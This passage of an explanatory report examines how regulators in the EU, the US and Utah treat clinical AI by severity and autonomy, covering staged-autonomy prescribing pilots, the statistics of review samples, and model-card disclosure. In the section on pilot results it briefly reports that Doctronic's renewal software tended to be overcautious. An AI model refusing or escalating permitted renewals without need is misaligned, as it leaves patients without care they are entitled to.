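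The amendments now in force delay the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. The Commission may also limit the Act's application where a sector's own law contains equivalent AI requirements. It would struggle to use that power to set aside Article 14 for medical devices unless lawmakers first added a similar duty to the device rules.

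The wider device reform was still under negotiation in September 2026. It would relax the classification rules for certain devices, according to Trevino in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection bodies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position would mean fewer independent checks. Its members sell such checks, but the concern is also relevant to Article 14, because a product moved from class IIa to a self-certified class I could lose its automatic high-risk status under the AI Act.

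### The incentive to claim human review

All these systems give a vendor a reason to state that a clinician reviews every output. Describing a product as an aid to diagnosis can lower its category from IV to III in the international matrix, and its class from III to IIb under the European guidance. In the United States, the same description can take a product out of device regulation if the product doesn't analyse images or signals.

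The regulator mainly assesses the intended use, which the vendor describes in its specifications, instructions and marketing. Hospitals may use the software quite differently. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA assumes that the clinician has "sufficient time and training" to examine the evidence. Its time limit concerns medical urgency, not workload. If a clinic gives a doctor 12 seconds to approve each non-urgent recommendation, the software's intended use and exemption stay the same.

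The FDA considers a product's level of automation when judging whether clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations, and it says that some developers may need usability testing to find out. But a clinician who can follow the reasoning in a test may not do so when busy, and a vendor that considers its product exempt does not have to apply for authorisation before selling it.

Hardian Health, a consultancy, argues that "clinician in the loop" has become a way for manufacturers to shift risk from their products to their users and keep a low device class. It encourages vendors with enough evidence to claim that clinicians can rely on the output directly. Hardian has a commercial interest, but it is right about the incentive. Still, a claim of human review isn't necessarily evasive, since review may be the only responsible way to start with a new product that has limited evidence.

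Skin Analytics took the more demanding route. In *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, it announced a class III certificate that lets DERM clear patients without a doctor checking its work. According to pharmaphorum's *Smartphone-based skin cancer diagnostic certified for use in UK*, DERM had earlier been on the British market in class I and then class IIa, and one pilot tested whether it could help family doctors decide on urgent referrals. British and EU classes are not directly comparable, so DERM's greater autonomy is not the only reason for its rise to class III.

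The company says DERM is 99.8% accurate in ruling out cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. If these are negative predictive values, about two in every 1,000 patients whom DERM clears have cancer, compared with 11 in 1,000 for dermatologists. Because most patients don't have cancer, clearing everyone would have been right roughly 93% of the time in the earlier British figures, in which DERM found almost 1,500 cancers in more than 23,000 patients. DERM's figure is much better than that, but its comparison with dermatologists depends on whether they assessed similar patients, which the company does not explain.

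The approval's main advantage is that it makes the claim testable. If DERM clears someone with melanoma, the company cannot argue that a dermatologist should have checked the result. HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026) reports that the company has since obtained a class III certificate for DERM Zero, a smartphone version aimed at primary care and pharmacies.

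IMDRF's 2025 document already includes one way to weaken the incentive. It recommends determining a product's risk category before taking risk controls into account, and it suggests assuming, when estimating risk, that the software will fail. If regulators treated a clinician's review as a risk control, they would classify an assistive product by what would happen if the clinician accepted a wrong output. But this would put many simple tools, such as warnings about drug interactions, in a high category. As a compromise, regulators could lower the category only if the vendor had tested its product with deliberate errors and shown that clinicians caught most of them.

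### An acne cream and a chemotherapy dose

Suppose one program prescribes a mild acne cream with no clinician involved, and another proposes a chemotherapy dose that an oncologist must approve. If severity should count for more than autonomy, the chemotherapy program needs stricter regulation even though it is less autonomous.

The international matrix gives the same result. It puts the acne program in category II because it treats a non-serious condition, and the chemotherapy program in category III because it helps treat a critical one. The corresponding European classes are IIa and IIb, although a literal reading of Rule 11 would put the chemotherapy program in class III.

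The American exemption could produce the opposite result, favouring the more dangerous product. The acne program can't qualify because it has no health professional to advise. The chemotherapy program might avoid active regulation if only one dose is clinically appropriate, the decision isn't urgent, and the oncologist can see how the software calculated the dose. The FDA also grades devices by risk, so it could still apply lighter requirements to the acne program, or it could use its backstop powers against the chemotherapy program.

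A simple calculation supports the matrix's ranking. Suppose each program handles 1,000 patients and is wrong 2% of the time. All 20 of the acne program's errors reach patients. If the oncologist catches 90% of the chemotherapy program's errors, only two reach patients. The acne program would then do more harm only if a wrong chemotherapy dose were less than ten times as harmful as a wrong cream. An overdose of chemotherapy can kill, while a wrong cream usually causes irritation or fails to work, and the patient can stop using it.

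Autonomy still matters a great deal within each program. If the oncologist approved doses without checking them, all 20 errors would reach patients, ten times as many as before. Severity should dominate when regulators compare very different treatments, because the harms range from a rash to death. When they compare two products for the same treatment, most of the difference in risk may come from whether anyone catches the errors.

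The acne example also depends on the program's narrow scope. If the vendor added isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects, the program would no longer be low-risk. Even if it prescribed only a mild cream, it could mistake a skin cancer for a stubborn spot and delay the diagnosis. A regulator would have to consider the diagnoses the software might miss as well as the drugs it can prescribe.

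Severity and autonomy could also determine different obligations. The severity of possible harm is a good guide to how much evidence a vendor should provide before sale, so the chemotherapy vendor should have to provide more, including evidence that oncologists catch wrong doses. Autonomy is a better guide to which safeguards must replace the missing reviewer. For the acne program, those could be regular audits, firm limits on what it may prescribe, and a clinician who can take over when a spot doesn't look like acne.

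## The Utah prescribing pilots and autonomy granted in stages

Utah is testing something close to that acne program. Nolla Health has been using AI to prescribe acne treatments there since October 2026, and Doctronic's chatbot has been processing prescription renewals since January. In both pilots, physicians approve every prescription at first, and the state lets them reduce their oversight in stages if the results are good enough.

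### What Doctronic can renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive state rules for companies that want to test AI, signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. Under the agreement, Doctronic's chatbot may renew a licensed provider's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new treatment or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, patients have to see a clinician, in person or remotely.

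The original list of medicines had 192 entries, ranging from low-risk products such as vitamin E and melatonin to much riskier drugs, including several blood thinners and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The list excludes controlled substances. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

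An outside identity service confirms who each patient is, partly to stop people from opening several accounts to get extra refills. The software then matches the patient's name to the one on the photographed label. If it can't, it turns the patient away and provides an email address for technical support. If the national database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a Utah-licensed physician.

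The chatbot must confirm the medicine's name, dose, frequency and route, the condition it treats, whether it is working, and any related symptoms. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue tests. The agreement requires escalation when a case falls outside clinical guidelines or exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity, but does not specify those thresholds.

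Before the questions begin, Doctronic must give its name and contact details, explain how it will use and share the patient's data, and provide the notices about AI and complaints. The patient has to acknowledge all this before continuing. The required disclosures do not include the software's error rate.

Doctronic's monthly reports to the state must include the number of requests the software accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, and a random sample of cases without patients' names. The company must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. Limiting the requirement to harm the company knows about is a weakness, because a patient who bleeds while taking a renewed blood thinner will probably go to a hospital, which may never contact Doctronic.

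The agreement preserves injured patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Nolla's later contract, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), prohibits such disclaimers from the start and requires the company to submit its terms for review before launch.

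### The three phases

Section 3C of the agreement's Schedule B reduces physician oversight in three phases. In phase one, for the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every AI decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, for the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and there is a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

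JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the 250 as renewals in each drug class, but the figure in section 3C is clearly 250 patients across the whole pilot. The office later changed the rule so that each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

The new rule is much stricter. If blood thinners made up 4% of requests, the original rule could have released them from prior review after about ten patients. If the groups are the nine classes in the original list, Doctronic now needs 2,250 reviewed prescriptions to move all nine to phase two. However, one class includes both aspirin and apixaban, a stronger blood thinner, so that class could still qualify with very few apixaban renewals.

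The test for moving to the next stage is less clear than the count. The agreement lists things to measure, including the share of requests that the AI approves, its rate of agreement with physicians, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy successfully, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric medicines, does set pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce reports that Legion needs more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. A regulator can more easily justify accepting a disappointing result if no figure was fixed in advance.

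### The licensing board's letter

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Its members argued that every renewal needs a new clinical assessment, because the patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. They also objected that they learned of the pilot only after it had started. Perrone reports that the five AI specialists who oversee it include no doctors. The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so the quality of the state's oversight matters a great deal.

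The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Officials also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, that the board's role was advisory, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They invited the board to examine the pilot's data and future proposals.

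That is a good answer for phase one, but the board's argument about reassessment applies mainly to the later phases, when medicine can reach a patient before any clinician has looked at the case. The office's May memorandum went further towards meeting the board's concerns. It proposed removing flecainide and adding several conditions for other higher-risk drugs:

- For three blood thinners, the chatbot would ask about bleeding, interacting medicines and recent or planned procedures. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, with a physician visit at about day 90 and twice a year after that, and recent laboratory results would have to be on file.
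- For steroids such as prednisone, the chatbot could not renew short tapering courses, and long-term users would need regular physician visits.
- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, patients would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

The same memorandum describes the list as already excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with these conditions.

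The national database shows the chatbot which medicines a patient has collected, but the memorandum acknowledges that the database doesn't reliably show recent test results, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or a doctor's recent decision to stop a drug. The office considered requiring access to the patient's medical record or a free video visit. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and that Doctronic record their reasons if they decline. Officials worried that a requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, citing an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

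### Results so far

About three months after launch, the state wrote on the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where the software and its physicians disagreed, and had rated the risk in each as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. There was not yet any robust evidence of benefit.

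After five months, physicians had agreed with the software in most cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that the software tended to be overcautious. The state has arranged for a third party to check the reported data.

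On 4 November, Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that the pilot was still in its initial phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every request. The original 12-month term had ended by then, so the state had presumably extended it. Ten months of operation had therefore produced evidence about an assistive system, but none about how patients fare when the software sends renewals by itself.

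### Nolla Health's acne pilot

The task for Nolla's software is harder than for Doctronic's because it diagnoses the condition and chooses the first treatment. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions and scan their faces from five angles. The software prescribes only topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a known reason not to use the medicine.

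ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages. In the first stage, which covers the first 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients and lasts at least eight weeks, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To advance, Nolla must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval.

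| Pilot | Review before issue | Review of every case after issue | Later monthly sample | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original terms | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% | No figure set |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | 10% | 95% |

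The state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Zach Boyd, who directs the office, told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that members of the licensing board had helped develop the Nolla pilot. A severe adverse event or critical system failure must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing everything. The company tested the software on more than 10,000 cases before launch, its chief medical adviser told KSL. The value of that testing depends on how closely the cases resembled real patients and on who decided the correct answers.

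### What 100 or 250 cases can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors. If the cases are independent and the true error rate is p, the chance of a clean run of n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 250 cases, the limit is about 1.2%, so 250 cases without an error can't rule out an error rate of 1%, though the true rate may be much lower. For Nolla's first 100 patients, the limit is about 3%.

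| Cases with no errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Chance of this result if 1 in 100 is wrong | Chance of this result if 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Almost zero | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | Almost zero | 5% |

These numbers are enough to find common errors, but not rare and dangerous ones. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, phase one would probably not reveal the problem. At that rate, a service that later handled 100,000 renewals would issue about 100 dangerous ones.

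The limits also assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 60%, 250 cases with no reported errors are compatible with an error rate of up to 2%. Nolla's use of two independent physicians should help, though less if both tend to miss the same things. The reviewed cases also have to resemble future ones. Results from healthy volunteers renewing a familiar blood pressure pill provide little information about an older patient with failing kidneys who takes nine medicines.

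An agreement target allows still more uncertainty. Nolla could reach 95% agreement with five disagreements in its first 100 cases, assuming one decision per patient, but its true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. Software that physicians would disagree with 8% of the time in the long run would have an 18% chance of meeting the target.

Monthly sampling is even less likely to catch rare errors. Suppose Doctronic handles 10,000 renewals in a month and ten are dangerous. A random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. Nolla's rule that physicians must also review every reported side effect is sensible because those cases are more likely to involve harm.

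### Agreement with physicians is not safety

All three pilots track agreement between the software and physicians, probably because it is easy to measure. But the two can agree and both be wrong. If both approve a blood thinner because the patient didn't mention an ulcer, the dangerous renewal will count as a success in the monthly report. Automation bias could further inflate the agreement rate if physicians see the software's decision before making their own.

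A high agreement rate may also reflect how many requests are fine to begin with. If physicians would approve 97% of requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time and catch no bad requests. That would meet a 95% target, though not Legion's.

Any estimate of how well the software catches bad requests would rest on a much smaller sample. Among 250 requests with a 3% refusal rate, only about eight should be refused. Even if the software caught all eight, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be 31%. A better test would give the software several hundred realistic cases that physicians had already decided it should refuse, including some in which the patient leaves out something important. The office says independent auditors will stress-test the pilots' safeguards, which could serve this purpose if the tests are large enough.

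The state compares the software's agreement with physicians to how often physicians agree among themselves, which is better than using a raw percentage. Physicians often differ on reasonable grounds, so nobody should expect 100% agreement. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish this comparison, along with the results that justified each change of phase. But equal rates can hide different mistakes. Two physicians might disagree mostly about whether a patient needs to be seen this month or next, while a few of the software's disagreements with them involve dangerous drug interactions. Doctronic's risk ratings help here, although they cover only the errors that a reviewer noticed.

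The evidence from before launch has a similar limitation. Doctronic's proposal cites a study, co-written by the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a medicine. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that found meaningful safeguards in the Doctronic pilot but limited evidence from before deployment.

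### Autonomy earned by evidence, and who bears the risk

The general argument for granting autonomy in stages is that laboratory tests can't fully predict how software will perform with real patients. If physicians review everything at first, the state can learn from real cases while limiting harm, and stop if the results are poor. Doctors already train this way. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that AI prescribers should meet rigorous standards similar to those for human doctors. The state's presentation to the licensing board lists a "digital residency" as one of several possible long-term models.

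The comparison with a junior doctor is limited because a doctor remains the same person after qualifying, while Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates and using clinical outcomes to train the AI further. The software in phase three may therefore differ from the version that physicians checked in phase one, and Schedule B doesn't require Doctronic to repeat phase one after an update.

The main objection is that patients bear the risk of the experiment. Suppose 1% of renewals are harmful and reviewers catch 60% of them. In phase one, with one renewal per patient, about one harmful renewal would get past the reviewers. In phase two, ten would reach patients, and physicians would find about six of them afterwards. Those reviews help more if they happen quickly, because a physician who finds a mistake the next day can phone a patient who has taken only one pill from a 90-day supply. The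 state has said that phase two reviews will happen soon after the prescription, but Schedule B doesn't set a deadline, so it is less clear than Nolla's weekly minimum.

The state replies that ordinary care carries risks too, an argument the office develops most fully in its May memorandum. Busy clinicians often approve queues of refill requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense emergency refills of many medicines without a prescriber's approval. Not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with an estimated 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Officials also argue that the data will be valuable because nobody can yet be confident about how safe or effective AI renewal is.

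The comparison with ordinary care is fair, though it has limits, which the office acknowledges. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic's pilot mainly covers long-term illness, where missing test results matter most. The estimate of deaths is only partly relevant, because people also stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and faster renewals would help only those who couldn't get a prescription in time. Users must already have had a prescription, so the people with the least access to medical care can't use Doctronic. The agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group, so it will be hard to tell whether the chatbot led patients to take their medicines more reliably.

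The reply is more convincing for Nolla. The likely harms of an acne cream are mild, so an error rate of up to 3% might be tolerable while physicians learn more. The same uncertainty about blood thinners is much more worrying. The office says it requires more evidence when the risk is higher, but Doctronic's current rule requires 250 prescriptions from every group of medicines, whether it contains vitamins or blood thinners.

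## What transparency documents should tell each reader as autonomy rises

Doctronic has to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, but it doesn't have to tell them how often the AI makes mistakes. Vendors that publish this figure usually do so in a transparency document, which describes a system's purpose, data, performance and limits. The older form is the instructions for use that come with most medical devices. The newer form is the model card, a short summary under fixed headings that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 for machine learning models of all kinds. Both describe a version of the software rather than a patient's case, so a clinic with a retinal camera would have the same card on file for everyone it screened.

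### A model card for the retinal camera

The card below is an illustration based mainly on the camera's pivotal trial. It is not the vendor's own document.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. The vendor would add the version number and release date. |
| Purpose | To detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy without an eye specialist |
| Patients | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
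| Operator | Clinic staff with about four hours of training |
| Input | Four photographs of the retina |
| Output | One result per patient, or a message that the photographs are unreadable |
| Training data | The vendor would give the number and source of the photographs, who graded them, and the patients' ages and ethnic backgrounds. |
| Test | 819 patients at ten primary care sites, compared with expert graders |
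| Performance | Sensitivity 87%, specificity 90% |
| Subgroups | In a separate study of young people, specificity was 79%. |
| Unreadable cases | 33 of 852 patients (4%), of whom 10 had disease |
| Known limits | Does not look for glaucoma or macular degeneration |
| Updates | The vendor would list each change and the results of retesting. |
| Responsible party | The vendor, which accepts liability in place of the clinician. It would add a named contact. |

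The row on unreadable cases changes the meaning of the row on performance, though it is easy to leave out. If a clinic did nothing for patients with unreadable photographs, it would detect 173 of 208 people with disease, a sensitivity of 83% instead of 87%.

A card for Epic's sepsis model would also need the alert threshold, because its accuracy figures can't be interpreted without it. If the training data row showed that the vendor had used almost no patients over 80, a geriatric clinic would have a reason to test the software before using it, though not proof that it performs badly.

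### The American source attributes and their removal

The United States briefly required something like this card for predictive tools supplied by vendors of certified electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that runs the certification programme, finalised a rule known as HTI-1 in 2023 that required these vendors to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each tool. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of them reported having it in 2021.

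According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the vendor would maintain it. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Users have had access to the attributes since January 2025.

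The HTI-1 rule suited assistive tools, and ONC evidently wrote it with a clinician looking at a screen in mind. It covered Epic's sepsis model, which Epic supplies as part of its own record software, but it did not apply to a company that sold only a retinal camera or a chatbot. For simpler tools based on clinical guidelines, HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that the rule left out software that starts an action without the user's knowledge.

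In October 2026, ONC finalised another rule, HTI-5, which abolishes the source attributes and the related risk management duties from 28 December. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026), but the final rule removes only 14 (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). ONC therefore dropped many of its planned cuts but still abolished the source attributes and related duties. Vendors will no longer have to keep their risk management practices and source attributes up to date (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026).

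ONC gave its reasons in its proposal in the Federal Register (2025). Vendors had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one, or that the disclosures had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm. In 2023 the agency had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models, but it now believed the expected benefits were not appearing. Vendors also complained that the rule burdened them but not other technology companies selling similar AI, and ONC said it lacked the authority to treat them all alike. A January 2025 executive order had also told agencies to review rules connected with the previous administration's AI policy.

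According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules. The government expects savings of $1.55 billion from all of HTI-5, not just the source attributes.

The argument about use is weaker than it sounds. When ONC published its proposal on 29 December 2025, the attributes had been available for only about a year, too short to judge a ten-year saving. Any record of who opened them would probably be in the vendors' systems, where the public couldn't see it. Still, ONC was right to ask whether any hospital had rejected or tested a tool because of the disclosures, and the lack of a public example weakens the case for them. The complaint about unequal treatment is also fair, but it supports extending the duty to other companies as much as abolishing it.

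The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that the change weakens oversight just when it should be getting stronger. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the label's real readers were the hospital teams that buy software, govern it and keep patients safe. Many of the tools are also exempt from FDA device review, although the exemption itself requires that clinicians can see the basis of a recommendation.

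Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and to require them again with every update. A large hospital network can probably insist on that, but a small rural clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. The loss of a federal minimum is therefore likely to matter most at sites with the fewest people to check the software.

Nonalgorithmic also uses a Medicare pilot, WISeR, to show why it matters who pays for a tool. WISeR's vendors use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance, and part of their pay comes from the money that denials save. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. A hospital or patient would want to know about the payment arrangement, but the source attributes probably wouldn't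 have revealed it, because WISeR is used for payment decisions and isn't a tool inside a certified health record.

### Disclosure under FDA guidance and the EU AI Act

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software is more relevant to autonomous products because it applies to medical devices regardless of who sells them. It recommends that the labelling state that the device uses AI and describe its inputs and outputs, how much of the workflow it automates, its performance overall and in subgroups, and its limits. It also includes an example model card. But the guidance is a draft for public comment, so vendors have no duty to follow it, and even final guidance of this kind is not binding.

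Article 13 of the EU AI Act will make similar disclosures compulsory, though for AI in medical devices only from August 2028. Vendors of high-risk systems must give deployers clear instructions for use that cover:

- the vendor's identity and contact details
- the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups
- foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
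- changes to the system that the vendor has planned in advance
- the arrangements for human oversight
- maintenance, including how often to expect software updates.

This is a good list for a hospital choosing a product, but it does not explicitly include the share of cases the system hands to a clinician, which a buyer of an autonomous system needs to know. Article 13 is also about information for deployers, so a vendor could fully comply without telling patients anything.

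### Who can act on a warning

Epic advises hospitals to discard early sepsis scores that lack a blood count. If a hospital ignores this advice, a doctor who knows about the problem can still discount the resulting alert. The retinal camera's card also includes a warning, which is that the software doesn't check for glaucoma, but without a specialist present, nobody in the clinic can apply that warning to a particular patient.

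A warning about an assistive system is mainly for the clinician who has to judge one output, but when the system is autonomous, someone has to act on the warning before the patient arrives. The vendor can make the system block the use it warns about, as Nolla does by refusing to prescribe to pregnant patients. The purchaser can arrange separate glaucoma checks, the regulator can narrow the authorised use, and an auditor can find out whether the block works. The patient should know about any risk that remains.

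These readers need different information than a clinician with a single case does. A purchaser needs enough detail about the tested scope to compare the trial's patients with its own, and it needs the escalation rate. Suppose a clinic screens 2,000 people a year with the retinal camera, 5% of them have disease, and 4% of cases are unreadable. The software would flag about 275 people and fail to read the photographs of another 80, so the clinic would need around 355 specialist appointments. The purchaser could not predict those extra 80 from sensitivity and specificity alone.

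Readers also need the escalation rate to interpret an accuracy figure. A vendor can make its software almost perfectly accurate by having it decide only the easiest tenth of cases and hand over the rest. If two products are both 99% accurate, but one escalates 5% of cases and the other 60%, the buyer of the second gets far fewer cases decided by the software.

Regulators and purchasers both need performance by subgroup, together with the number of patients in each group. If the software finds disease in 19 of the 20 people over 75 who have it, its measured sensitivity in that group is 95%, but the true figure could be as low as 75%.

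An auditor needs the update history to know which results belong to which version. Everyone responsible for the system needs a failure plan. If a faulty update made the camera miss disease for three weeks, the clinic would need to know who could switch it off and how to find the patients it had wrongly cleared. Patients probably won't read an update history, but they need the name of an organisation that will be accountable for the result.

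The table shows how each disclosure should change with the degree of autonomy. The middle column is for systems like the one that sends a blood pressure order after half an hour unless a doctor cancels it.

| Disclosure | Assistive | Acts unless a clinician cancels | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Clinician, with the purchaser | Clinician, and whoever sets that clinician's workload | Purchaser, regulator, auditor and patient |
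| Tested scope | Short warnings next to the output | The same, plus how much time clinicians had to cancel in testing | Limits the software enforces, and out-of-scope cases it can't recognise |
| Performance by subgroup | Software alone, and clinicians using it | The same, plus the share of errors clinicians cancelled in time | Software alone, with patient numbers and the error rate among unreviewed results |
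| Escalation rate | Share of cases with no output | Share of actions held for approval | Share of cases handed over, and how long those patients wait |
| Update history | Changes that affect how to read the output | The same, plus changes to the time limit | Every change, with results of retesting |
| Failure plan | How to work without the software | What happens to pending actions if alerts stop working | Who can stop the system, and how to trace and recall patients |
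| Responsible party | Vendor's contact for faults | The same, plus the clinician on duty to cancel | Organisation that answers to patients for the result |

The rows are the same for an acne program and a chemotherapy program, but the chemotherapy entries need larger studies to support them because the treatment is more dangerous.

### Performance and explanation

The strongest philosophical objection to this disclosure is that results matter more than explanations. Alex John London argued along these lines in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors could see that aspirin worked, so they prescribed it for decades before anyone understood how. If a well-run trial shows that a retinal camera finds disease reliably, a clinic has little reason to also demand an explanation of how it works.

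This is a good argument against requiring software to explain each output, and it becomes stronger as autonomy rises. Such explanations are often unreliable. One shown next to a sepsis alert might still help a doctor question the alert, but with an autonomous system, no clinician is there to read the explanation.

But it isn't a good argument against transparency documents, most of which concern performance. A trial shows that one version of the software worked in one kind of patient under certain conditions. Without the tested scope and the update history, a purchaser can't tell whether that result applies to the product it is buying. Aspirin comes with similar information, in a leaflet that covers dose, side effects and who shouldn't take it.

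Some information about how a system works is still useful when its performance can't be measured well enough. Suppose a clinic has only 30 patients with a rare eye condition. Even if the camera made no errors on them, its true error rate for that group could be nearly 10%. Knowing whether the training data included such eyes would then be one of the few clues available. The argument for relying on performance data justifies dropping some disclosures for large, well-studied groups, but is much less convincing for small ones.

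### Whether anyone reads or completes the documents

Requiring disclosure does little good if vendors leave the important fields blank. Before the source attributes existed, Jonathan Lu and colleagues (2022) compared the documentation of 12 Epic models with 15 published reporting guidelines. The median document contained only 39% of the applicable items. Most documents described the intended use and the predicted outcome, but far fewer covered validation outside the original data or how Epic would monitor and update the model. These are some of the fields that matter most when no clinician reviews the output, so voluntary disclosure doesn't look like a promising basis for autonomous systems.

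Some evidence suggests that institutions use the documents even if clinicians don't. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to an online guide, reports that the federal requirement led several large academic medical centres to adopt model cards in their AI governance programmes. The guide's checklist makes the source attributes a condition of accepting a clinical AI tool. The account of adoption is brief and gives no figures, and it doesn't establish that anyone rejected a tool after reading its card. Still, it suggests that how often doctors and nurses open a label is a poor measure of its value.

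Clinicians have to apply the warnings for assistive systems, but the evidence on reading suggests that few will open a 31-item document during a night shift. It would be better to give them one or two sentences in the alert itself, such as a note that the blood count is missing, and leave the full document to the committee that buys the software.

Transparency documents for autonomous systems may be more likely to get a careful reading, because purchasers, regulators and auditors read documents as part of their jobs, but nobody seems to have tested this. Requiring purchasers to complete part of the card could also encourage careful reading. For example, they could enter how common the disease is among their own patients and confirm that those patients fall within the tested scope. A clinic that had to write down that a fifth of its patients were outside the scope would find the problem harder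 to overlook.

### What patients should know

Patients need a much shorter document than purchasers do. For the retinal camera, a clinic could tell them that a computer program, not a doctor, read their photographs and that the test doesn't check for glaucoma. It could also tell them how often people with a clear result turn out to have disease, when to come back, and how to ask for a human to review the photographs.

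The vendor can't supply the second of these facts by itself. In the pivotal trial, about 1 in 23 people whom the camera cleared had the disease. If only 5% of a clinic's patients had the disease, the figure would be about 1 in 136. Only the clinic can estimate which figure is closer for its own patients.

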